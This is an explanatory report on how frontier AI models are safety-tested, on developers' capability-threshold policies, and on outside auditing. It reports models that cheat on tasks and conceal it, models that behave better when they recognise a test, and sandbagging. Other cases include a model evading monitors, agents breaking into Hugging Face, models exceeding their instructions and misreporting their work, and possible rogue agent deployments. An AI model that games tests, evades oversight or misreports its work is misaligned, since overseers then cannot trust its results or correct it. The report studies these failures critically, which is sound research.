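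None of the rules is clearly right. Scoring a cheating attempt as a failure assumes that the model could not have done the task honestly, when it may just have found the shortcut easier. Scoring it as a success assumes that it could have. METR considers none of the three numbers a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That conclusion may well be correct, but the test designed to measure performance on long tasks contributed little to it.

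More long tasks would help, because a few disputed attempts would matter less. But to know how long a task takes a person, testers usually have to pay someone to do it, and a 270-hour task is nearly seven weeks of skilled work. Clearer instructions might reduce the cheating, since METR believes the wording of prompts and tasks affects how often it happens. But they would not help if the model learned to cheat in ways the testers don't notice.

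### Models that recognise the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. The simplest way to measure it is to count how often the model mentions being tested in its written reasoning. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), by OpenAI and the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, reported that this rate rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reported that it rose from 20% to 80% during the training of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

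These figures are lower bounds, because a model may recognise a test without writing that down. Li and colleagues instead asked models directly. They collected 746 records of AI conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and had 12 models judge which were which. They scored each model by how often it would rate a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen record of real use. Guessing would give 50%. The models scored from 76% to 89%, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored highest within its family.

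Asking models whether they are being tested gives something closer to an upper bound on how often they notice tests unprompted, since a model that can spot a test when asked may never think about it otherwise. The result also depends on models answering honestly, which nobody has verified.

How much awareness matters depends on what the model does with it. In the worst case, a model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test and misbehaves at some rate r otherwise. If it recognises a share a of the tests, testers will see misbehaviour at the rate

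(1 − a) × r,

so the true rate is 1/(1 − a) times what they measured. At 20.6% awareness, the test understates the problem by a factor of about 1.3, which a safety margin could easily cover. At 80% the factor is 5, and at 99% it is 100. Put another way, if a model recognises 80% of the tests, 3,000 clean trials contain only 600 that say anything about real use.

The best comparison with real use suggests that models don't usually behave better in tests. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six OpenAI models behaved in a safety test and in similar situations from anonymised records of OpenAI's coding tool. The test checked whether an agent respects a warning it comes across during its work. All six models did worse in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae's *OpenAI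 admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). They mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs and in 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

The results depended on what the model guessed the test was for. Infobae reports that models heeded the warning 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about heeding it. When they thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in their material, the figure was only 22.8%, perhaps because they took the warning itself for a trick. Hsu and Arnesen then checked this with an experiment. Telling a model only that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it the right or wrong purpose shifted the results substantially in opposite directions. The test and real situations were only approximately matched, and six models from one company are a small sample. But if awareness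 of being tested may push the result either way, a developer can't correct for it with a fixed margin.

A newer model seems to fit the worst case better. In the blog post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested Claude Fable 5.2, which is Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards, on a task that tempts a model to cheat. The model took the forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when one added line said the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same line lowered the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. The result also doesn't contradict the OpenAI experiment, because the added line hinted at what the benchmark measured.

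Developers have responded by making tests more realistic. OpenAI takes real conversations, removes identifying details, and has a new model continue them. In coding tests, a second model imitates the software tools' replies. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that inconsistencies in those replies can still reveal the test, and that an environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. Anthropic has also worked on making its tests realistic, but its *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

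Another approach is to alter the model's internal signals associated with recognising a test. Li and colleagues cite several studies in which this changed the model's safety-relevant behaviour. The method can show whether a good score depends on the model's awareness of being tested, but it requires access to the model's internals.

### Failures that belong to the testers

Elicitation is supposed to ensure that failure on a task reflects the model's limits rather than the testers' methods, but methods tuned to one model may not suit the next.

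Li and colleagues measured this effect while studying evaluation awareness, a model's ability to spot tests. Earlier researchers had picked five questions that drew out this ability well in one model, then used them on every model. Li and colleagues instead searched a pool of 20 questions for the best combination for each model, using part of the data to choose and the rest to check. Questions that worked very well on one model could do little better than chance on another. The fixed set understated some models' scores by up to 8 percentage points, and a tester who used only that set would have attributed the gap to the models rather than the questions.

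The same problem affects more important tests. Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 4.6 could time rare harmful actions to avoid detection. According to thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, the company found that it had under-elicited the model so badly that it had little confidence in the result, and it had no other test. The expert teams in the Mythos 5.2 biology exercise reported serious problems with the software around the model, so their low feasibility scores may partly reflect the software rather than the model.

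More tools and longer tasks create more places for problems to arise. A wrong answer to an exam question usually has one cause, but an agent that fails after six hours may have misread an instruction, lost its notes or run into a broken program. Someone has to read the record to find out which.

A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, reports two motives that Anthropic considers possible. The model might be reluctant to behave dishonestly, even in a test that requires it, or it might want to improve its chances of deployment or reduce the monitoring it faces. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic had a model look for signs of sandbagging in 1,000 records from its dangerous-capability tests. Anthropic thought a model was unlikely to sandbag without ever mentioning it in its reasoning.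 thezvi objects that this assumption would fail when the danger became serious, because a model able to hide its abilities well would also avoid writing about doing so.

The cautious remedy is to assume that the model has the ability even if it fails the test, as thezvi recommends for the test of rare harmful actions. This takes little effort and avoids the problem of elicitation. But the developer then needs safeguards that work against a capable model, and may restrict models that are harmless.

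### What a single question leaves out

Even a well-elicited answer to a well-chosen question may reveal little about how people use a model. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations*, published on 13 November 2026, admits that when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means that the model scored better on tests that someone built. The post is mainly about what models tend to do when people ask for something harmful or risky, and it criticises two common habits.

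Tests that use a single prompt can miss failures because people often get harmful information out of a model gradually. A model that handles the first message well may give a harmful answer to the fifth. Business Standard describes Anthropic's example of a romance scam. The user says they want to help a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner, and asks a series of questions that each seem harmless. Only the whole conversation shows that the user intends to target vulnerable people. Anthropic recommends having another AI model play the user and react to each answer, and failing the tested model if it responds inappropriately at any point.

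The other habit is to count refusals. A model that refuses every question about suicide gets a perfect refusal score and gives no help to someone in danger. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that Anthropic counts such a refusal as a failure. In biology and cybersecurity, a good answer often helps with the legitimate part of a request and withholds the dangerous details. A refusal rate counts that answer the same as full compliance.

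Public rankings already address some of this criticism. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index on 1 December that rewards models for answering harmless requests as well as refusing harmful ones. It also tests whether common tricks can get around a model's refusals. A model can no longer get a high score by refusing everything, although the score still depends more on whether a model answers than on how good the answer is.

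The proposed remedies introduce their own errors. Long conversations produce far more text than people can read, so developers use AI models as graders. Business Standard reports that Anthropic has noted several faults in these graders. They may favour longer answers or models from their own company, and they may pass an answer containing harmful information because it also includes a warning. Anthropic recommends checking the graders against human experts and reporting the statistical uncertainty of every score.

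Tests for dangerous capabilities have a similar problem with format. Epoch AI reviewed the companies' published reports and found that automatically graded closed questions made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological risk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. The shares may have changed since. Scores on such questions are easy to compare across models, but the novice trial showed that written scores can be a poor predictor of success in a laboratory.

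The gap is widest for agents. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that results can vary for more reasons when a model becomes part of a larger system, and for more still when several agents work together.

### When a clean result supports a claim of safety

In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) recommends treating an AI evaluation like any other experiment, by asking what it measured and which claims the measurement supports.

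A developer can argue that a model is unable to cause a harm only if the test is no harder than causing the harm. A model that fails to exploit an unpublished flaw may still do great damage by using published flaws on systems that nobody has updated. The model must also have been trying to succeed at the test, and the testers must have drawn out its abilities at least as well as an attacker will during the period the claim has to cover.

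To argue that a model behaves well, a developer needs test scenarios that resemble the real situations where bad behaviour would matter. The model must behave the same way whether or not it recognises the test, and the graders must notice when it misbehaves. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI systems, adds that the further training developers often do after finding a problem may make the behaviour harder to detect without removing it.

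Redwood argues that a clean assessment should change anyone's mind only if it would probably have caught a bad model. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its model is seriously misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its makers did not intend. If the tests would catch 90% of such models, a clean result lowers that chance to about 1%. If they would catch half, it falls only to about 5%, and if they would catch one in ten, to about 9%. More tests help only if they would fail for different reasons. Three independent tests that each catch half of bad models together catch 87.5% of them, but if a model can recognise all three as tests, they are little better than one.

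Nobody knows how often these tests catch a misaligned model, because no one has a collection of misaligned frontier models to try them on. Visible misbehaviour gives a rough indication. METR was reassured that OpenAI had caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating and concealing misbehaviour, since this suggested that OpenAI would also catch worse tendencies. METR added that it might worry more if future models showed far fewer such problems, because they might have learned to evade detection. Fewer visible problems could therefore mean that a model behaves better or that the test catches less, and METR thinks a traditional pre-release test cannot establish which.

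### Whether better tests can keep pace

One can reply that every one of these faults has a remedy and that test builders can use the new models too, and there is good evidence for this. The models that did better in OpenAI's warning test also tended to do better in real use, so the test still ranked them usefully even though most of them recognised it. OpenAI also gives AI agents a large computing budget to search for misbehaviour, changing the task after each attempt. These agents have found models using other people's credentials and inventing records to replace lost data, some of which a fixed list of questions would probably have missed.

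This reply is strongest when testers are looking for danger, because more capable auditors should find more of it, but weaker when a developer wants to show that a model is not dangerous. An auditor that finds nothing may have tested a safe model or one whose dangerous behavior it could not detect, and the advances that improve the auditor also improve the model under test.

Timing is also a problem. Four days before the Fable 5.2 result, peralice had written that models often keep cheating even when they are obviously in a test. New tests take time to build and check against real use, while the next model may arrive within months. A developer could wait for the new tests, but if it doesn't, it is relying on evidence about earlier models.

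Keeping a test safe limits how realistic it can be. Ryan reports that after incidents in its own testing, Anthropic temporarily stopped running many evaluations that give models internet access, and added live monitoring to the web-search tests that still need a connection. That was sensible, because a capable model can do real damage during a test. But real users give models internet access, and a closed imitation of the internet is probably easier for a model to recognise as a test.

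## How developers tie checks to capability levels

Developers have to act on test results even when the tests are imperfect, and the week of a launch is a bad time to start deciding what a worrying result means. The largest companies have therefore written policies that set out their response beforehand. Each policy commits the company to having certain protections in place before it goes further with a model that reaches a stated level of a dangerous ability.

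### The if-then design

Developers start by listing dangerous abilities. When OpenAI revised its policy in 2025, it limited tracking to dangers that meet five criteria. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* lists these as plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and immediate or irreversible. Requiring a danger to be measurable makes sense, because a threshold that nobody can test for would never trigger anything. But some abilities are hard to measure because they interfere with the tests themselves. One is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) includes it only as a "research category", which OpenAI studies without holding models to a fixed threshold.

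For each ability on the list, the developer sets a threshold and decides when to test for it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 had two triggers for a full round of tests. One was a fourfold increase in "effective compute", which combines computing power with improvements in training methods, and the other was six months' worth of further training and better elicitation. The first trigger catches jumps in ability from a bigger training run, and the second catches gradual increases in danger as people learn to use a model better.

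The last step is to match a model's protections to the thresholds. Under the same policy, Anthropic could release a model with its standard protections, called ASL-2 (for AI Safety Level), if the model was far enough below the thresholds. If the model had passed a threshold, Anthropic had to put the stricter ASL-3 protections in place before releasing it. Anthropic also had to run a follow-up assessment to confirm that ASL-3 was enough, since a large enough jump in capability could take a model past two levels at once.

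Tests often don't settle whether a model has reached a capability threshold. If developers must apply protections only once tests prove the capability, they can release a model without those protections whenever the results are unclear, and developers with weak tests have the most freedom to do so. Some developers therefore apply the protections as soon as they can't rule the capability out. This rule is sounder because testers can easily underestimate a model. But if testers can never rule a capability out, every new model gets the strictest protections and the threshold no longer distinguishes between models.

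Many policies lack some of these parts. METR compared the policies of 12 companies and found that nine specified when or how often the company would test, and seven included a commitment to elicit a model's full ability. Eight listed conditions under which the company would halt development, but those of Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI did not.

### Three policies compared

Three of the most detailed policies are the *Preparedness Framework*, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

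| | Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks covered | Chemical and biological weapons; automated research; sabotage by the model itself | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattack; AI self-improvement | CBRN weapons; cyberattack; harmful manipulation; misalignment together with automated AI research |
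| Levels | A threshold for each risk; notes on the older AI Safety Levels in an appendix | High and Critical | Critical Capability Levels and, in some areas, Tracked Capability Levels |
| What triggers a new assessment | The schedule for Risk Reports, set at three to six months in version 3.0 | A new frontier model, a large jump in an internal agent's ability, or a major change in how people can use an existing model | Early-warning tests during a model's life |
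| Required protections | Measures in a public roadmap, which Anthropic treats as goals; stricter ones recommended for the whole industry | At High, safeguards before release; at Critical, also during development | Security and release protections matched to the level; a safety case before broad release |
| Who decides | Anthropic's leadership, with outside review of some Risk Reports | OpenAI's leadership, advised by an internal safety group and overseen by a board committee | An internal governance body, which must approve the safety case |

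OpenAI's policy is the closest of the three to the original if-then design because reaching a stated capability level directly triggers a stated duty. Google DeepMind also requires a safety case. ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework* describes this as a document that the governance body must approve before any broad release. Anthropic has moved furthest from fixed duties. It now relies mainly on publishing its goals and its own risk assessment so that outsiders can judge both.

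Google DeepMind introduced its tracked levels in April 2026. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent review of that version, welcomes the levels and a higher minimum standard of security. It finds the new governance section thin and objects that the framework still depends on the company's own judgment, with little outside accountability.

The companies can rewrite these policies at any time. Anthropic went from version 3.0 to version 3.4 in less than five months. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would revise its framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of that framework dates from December 2023. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, describes the replacement rules for training as still in progress. In November, OpenAI was still grading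 new models as High or Critical. It had announced much of its stricter practice in blog posts, including checks before training continues. Outsiders therefore have to piece OpenAI's rules together from several documents, and it is easier for the company to quietly abandon a practice announced in a blog post than one written into a numbered policy.

### GPT-6 Astra reaches the Critical level

GPT-6 Astra is the fullest public example of the design at work. Under OpenAI's framework, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can do either of two things. The first is to find and exploit zero-day flaws (flaws unknown to the software's maker) of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, without human help. The second is to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal.

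On the evening of 6 August 2026, after a few days of tests on the unfinished model, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule this out. It announced the conclusion the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Because of this doubt, the company paused all internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, extended monitoring to every use of the model as an agent, and arranged for government agencies and outside safety organisations to test it.

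OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also attributes the slowdown to OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face in July. For two weeks, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests that this may be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model's development specifically because of its cyber abilities.

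Further tests removed the doubt. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Astra might have seen those flaws in its training data, so OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs. Astra did far better on this version than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then tested it against a well-protected browser and a well-protected operating system. For the browser, it built an attack that ran commands on the underlying computer when the browser opened a file. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to go from an ordinary user's rights to full control.

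OpenAI declared that the model had reached the Critical level. Its published examples cover a browser engine, a browser and an operating system, and whether those amount to "many" critical systems is a matter of judgment. OpenAI chose the cautious reading, but the wording would also have allowed another company to conclude from the same results that the model was still some way below the threshold.

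OpenAI's framework allows the release of a model rated Critical, but requires protections strong enough to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, both from people misusing the model and from the model acting on its own. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in misuse tests that used tricks to extract forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. To test for unauthorised action, it used the hardest tasks from the test behind the Hugging Face break-in and left the surrounding security systems open to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get at those systems in 56% of runs, and Astra did so in none.

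Both results are large improvements, but neither shows that the protections are sufficient. Prompts in the refusal tests still got through 8.5% of the time, so the company depends on filters and monitoring behind the refusals. OpenAI revised the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 9 September to add that a lack of observed failures does not prove the model is reliable in every setting. The card also reports that Astra can control its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol could. When testers told Astra to evade OpenAI's internal monitors, it sometimes succeeded, so one of the backstops against bad behaviour had become weaker even though the model behaved better in the tests.

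OpenAI's framework has no figure comparable to the 91.5%. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from 2025, had pointed out that the sections on safeguards do not specify how much assurance the safeguards must provide, and concluded that the framework was not much of a commitment. The Astra decision partly supports this criticism, since OpenAI defined the capability level in advance, in some detail, but judged the adequacy of the protections afterwards.

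### Limited release

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after saying it could not rule out the Critical level. For ordinary customers, the model was configured to refuse advanced cyber requests, and for accounts that OpenAI considered higher-risk, it refused requests on a broader range of topics. At first, only a small group of testers could use the advanced cyber functions. OpenAI planned to extend them to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

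A limited release is useful because the decision about a model usually depends on the user and the function. Astra's skill at finding flaws makes it dangerous in an attacker's hands and valuable to the people who maintain a browser. Releasing the full model to everyone would have given both groups that skill, while withholding the model entirely would also have denied most customers the help they want with spreadsheets and ordinary programming. A staged release also allowed OpenAI to learn from a few known users before relying on its protections against many unknown ones.

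The restrictions also block useful work. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged its restrictions would prevent some agencies and businesses from fixing their own weaknesses while AI-assisted attacks were increasing. OpenAI's filters could also interrupt tasks that have no obvious link to security, especially long ones. ChatGPT users may be able to review a paused action and continue, but if a company runs the model through its own software, the task stops. Small organisations with few security staff are the most exposed to attack, and they are probably the least likely to apply for a special programme or to get into it early.

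The restrictions also depend on how well the refusals and filters work. OpenAI does not keep the advanced functions in a separate product, so a user who gets past the protections may obtain much of what the selected testers have. Riley's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber, an Astra model built to keep vulnerability research in scope* describes a later attempt to separate these functions from the general model. GPT-6 Cyber is a version of Astra for authorised security research, and OpenAI trained it to attack only the targets that a researcher has permission to test. This training addresses the problem of a helpful model going beyond those targets, but OpenAI still has to decide which researchers to trust.

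### GPT-6.1 Astra and the bar for behaviour

OpenAI announced in late September that it had held back GPT-6.1 Astra (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). The model "didn't quite meet the bar" (quoted in Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026). It tended to exceed its instructions and misreport its work. Limiting the release would have done little to help, because these problems would have affected any customer, however carefully OpenAI chose them.

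OpenAI held GPT-6.1 Astra back on its own judgment because of alignment evaluations, for which it has published no threshold comparable to its definitions of High and Critical. The capability levels did not decide the case. OpenAI had already released a model at the Critical level, and nothing in its explanation suggests that GPT-6.1 Astra had reached a new level.

That is to its credit, but outsiders can't tell what standard a model has to meet. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. According to the system card, which thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, it performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. That resembles one of the faults that led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. The newer model may well have been much better than the shelved one, and the fault may have been minor.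 But without a published standard, nobody outside OpenAI can check whether the model met the same standard or OpenAI lowered it. thezvi adds that tests become more misleading as models improve, so he treats an unchanged score as a decline.

The card also rates GPT-6.2 Astra as High in AI self-improvement. No earlier model that OpenAI released to customers had this rating. The framework requires safeguards before a model rated High is released, and OpenAI reported stronger monitoring and alignment checks. thezvi doubts that these would be enough in the situations where they matter most.

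Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra was also a fairly easy test of OpenAI's restraint, because customers could keep using GPT-6 Astra and a replacement arrived less than two months later. Holding back a model for a year while a rival sold something better would be much harder, and a promise made in advance is meant for that situation.

### Why Anthropic dropped its pause pledge

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in September 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next capability level. That version allowed looser restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a bad actor scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Later versions also let Anthropic consider lowering its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold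 without comparable ones. Version 3.0 removed the commitment to pause on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* reports Anthropic's reasoning that if one developer pauses while its rivals continue, the world may end up less safe, because a company that takes fewer precautions may build the dangerous model instead. The new policy therefore separates what Anthropic intends to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic (2026) presents the measures in its Frontier Safety Roadmap as public goals, on which it will report its progress, rather than as binding commitments.

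This argument assumes that rivals would continue and that they would be less careful, and both claims are hard to verify. A company with a product to sell has an interest in believing them. Every leading developer can make the same argument about the others, and if they all act on it, nobody pauses, even if each would prefer that everyone did. But a promise that a company would break under pressure protects no one, and it may be better for people to know beforehand that the company wouldn't keep it.

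The companies' behaviour since February doesn't fully support either side. OpenAI slowed Astra in August without assurance that others would do the same. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that Anthropic delayed the pretraining of new frontier models by six weeks and said the decision was unrelated to any safety incident. So developers will sometimes slow down without a binding pledge, but these delays lasted weeks, and the companies chose when to start and end them.

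### Clauses about competitors

A year earlier, OpenAI had given itself room to respond to rivals. AINews' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* highlighted a provision in OpenAI's 2025 framework that lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

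A clause that lets a developer lower its protections when a competitor's are weaker turns the marginal-risk argument into company policy. The condition that the developer's safeguards stay stronger than the competitor's is meant to stop two companies from repeatedly citing each other to reduce their protections. It is less effective against a careless third company. If one developer released a dangerous model with no filters, every other developer with such a clause could argue for protections only slightly better than none, limited only by its own estimate of the overall risk.

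The current version of Anthropic's policy also has an appendix of commitments related to competitors. ConductAtlas notes a narrower point from Google DeepMind, that its security measures bring their full benefit only if the rest of the industry adopts them too. If five companies have models of similar ability and one guards its weights well, a thief can steal from one of the other four. That weakens the case for expensive security at a single company, though much less if its model is clearly ahead.

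Developers also say they cannot see what their rivals are doing. According to InfoCom, OpenAI said it had suspended the training and evaluation of its most capable models without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards, and that this had hurt its competitive position. It now argues for shared standards, so that taking more precautions does not put a company behind. Shared standards would remove much of the case for competitor clauses, because a company could no longer claim that it had to guess what its rivals were doing. Developers would also have to give up some of the flexibility they have written into their own policies.

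### How much is left to judgment

A 2025 review of developers' frameworks found that much of their wording leaves room for discretion. OpenAI's "sufficiently minimize" is one example. Another is in its November 2026 account of how it manages risk, where OpenAI says that its decisions at each stage "may be reviewed" with its internal Safety Advisory Group. That wording would allow a decision that the group never saw.

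Developers have legitimate reasons for such wording. OpenAI published its first framework in December 2023, well before any model came near the levels it described, and a detailed rule written then could easily have required the wrong protections. Companies also learn from incidents that nobody foresaw. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI extended its monitoring and cut off internet access during frontier training without having to wait for a model to reach a new threshold.

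The same incident shows a weakness of tying protections to estimated capability. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the uses of its models that it considered most dangerous. It was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated what that model could do, according to Constantin's report of an account by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Stricter wording would not have helped, because an if-then rule has no effect when the developer wrongly believes its condition has not been met. OpenAI responded by making some protections less dependent on its capability estimates. For any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, it now requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning and testing that involves tools, regardless of the results of dangerous-capability tests.

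Who exercises this discretion also matters, and outsiders can find that hard to establish. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*. Anthropic's policy partly addresses the problem by setting rules for how outside reviewers of its Risk Reports are chosen and what access they get. The reviewers can criticise a report, but the company still makes the decision about the model.

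## Who does the testing and what they are allowed to see

Outside reviewers can criticise only what a company lets them see, while the company's own staff have the most access. Employees can run a model without its safeguards, return to earlier versions from training, read internal records and question the engineers, so they can draw the broadest conclusions. But the company pays them, gains from the release they are judging, and decides what to publish. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes this as companies "checking their own homework" and cites the practice's poor record in other industries.

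Competitors can also test each other's models. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models and published the results. A rival has the expertise and little reason to be lenient. But the two companies tested only models that were already public, so the results came too late to affect their release.

### Non-profit evaluators

METR and Apollo Research are two of the best-known outside evaluators. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, according to METR's *Featured Research*, though Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have supplied access and tokens. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* reports that METR's money comes from private donors, foundations and public bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute.

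Outside testers have usually accessed a nearly finished model through an API, an interface that lets their programs send requests to the model. Axios reported in July 2026 that testers often share a single connection and quickly reach its usage cap. Some told Axios that they now get days with a model instead of weeks.

A token cap restricts tests of agents the most. The AI Security Institute's ten attempts at its simulated network attack could use up to a billion tokens in all. Suppose five testers running this test share a connection limited to 500 million tokens a day. Each could need ten days to finish, which may be longer than the whole test window. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn that such limits can make evaluations less rigorous, and add that the European Union's code of practice calls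 for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means.

METR got much more access in a pilot in February and March 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it use their most capable internal models, showed it the models' unedited reasoning, and told it how their staff used and monitored AI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) judged that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not make it very hard to stop. API access to one finished model would not have been enough to reach this conclusion about whole companies. The companies decided which of their confidential information METR could disclose, but had no right to approve the report itself.

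Even testers with generous access may not see everything at first. After the Hugging Face break-in, METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating what its agents had done. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that the work took six days over three visits. OpenAI supplied a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after the researchers had pointed out gaps. If they had stopped after two days, they would have based their findings on the incomplete set.

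### Government institutes

Taxpayers fund the government institutes, so the institutes don't need a developer's money. But they can test an unreleased model only if its developer cooperates or the law requires the developer to provide it.

Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts the American institute's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's, which would make the British budget roughly $80 million. The American institute, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, lost one director within days of the appointment in April and the next after a few months. In August, members of Congress began asking why its reports on the safety of AI systems had stopped appearing. In November, it had no permanent director and was no longer publishing its research.

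The UK institute, by contrast, published its results for Mythos Preview the same month Anthropic announced the model. It also described the conditions and limits of its tests, so readers could judge how far the results applied. A developer or government agency can still learn of dangers from a secret test, but the test gives customers and the public no reason for confidence.

Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had become involved too, and that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear this could make the centre soften its findings to suit the technology industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring it more attention and money. Both may be right, and publishing the results again would be the easiest way to answer the critics.

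Government testers also need someone to check them. Under an executive order of June 2026, the director of the National Security Agency helps set a classified standard for dangerous cyber ability and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that this leaves no independent expert to catch mistakes.

### What an auditor can claim

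Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lowest level, the auditor mostly takes the company's word. At each higher level, the auditor checks more of the company's claims directly. At the highest, the audit should be reliable even if the company tries to deceive the auditor.

| Level | Time and access | Example of what the auditor can claim | What the auditor can still miss |
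|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; API access to several versions, with filters on or off; a few internal documents | Standard tests found no evidence of a dangerous ability | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; gaps between written policy and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial access to model internals, with protections removed; samples of training logs; safety cases; staff interviews | The company's own test results hold up when repeated, and it followed its release procedure | Problems in areas not sampled; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
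| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models; continuous monitoring; the right to examine any decision | The company has carried out no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Compromised monitoring; collusion among several parties; tampered hardware |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records; hardware checks; unannounced inspections | The company has kept to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

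Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. These might include any company that, within the past year, had produced a system no more than three months behind the best at the time. In January 2026, they considered AAL-1 achievable immediately and AAL-2 achievable by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only with heavy investment.

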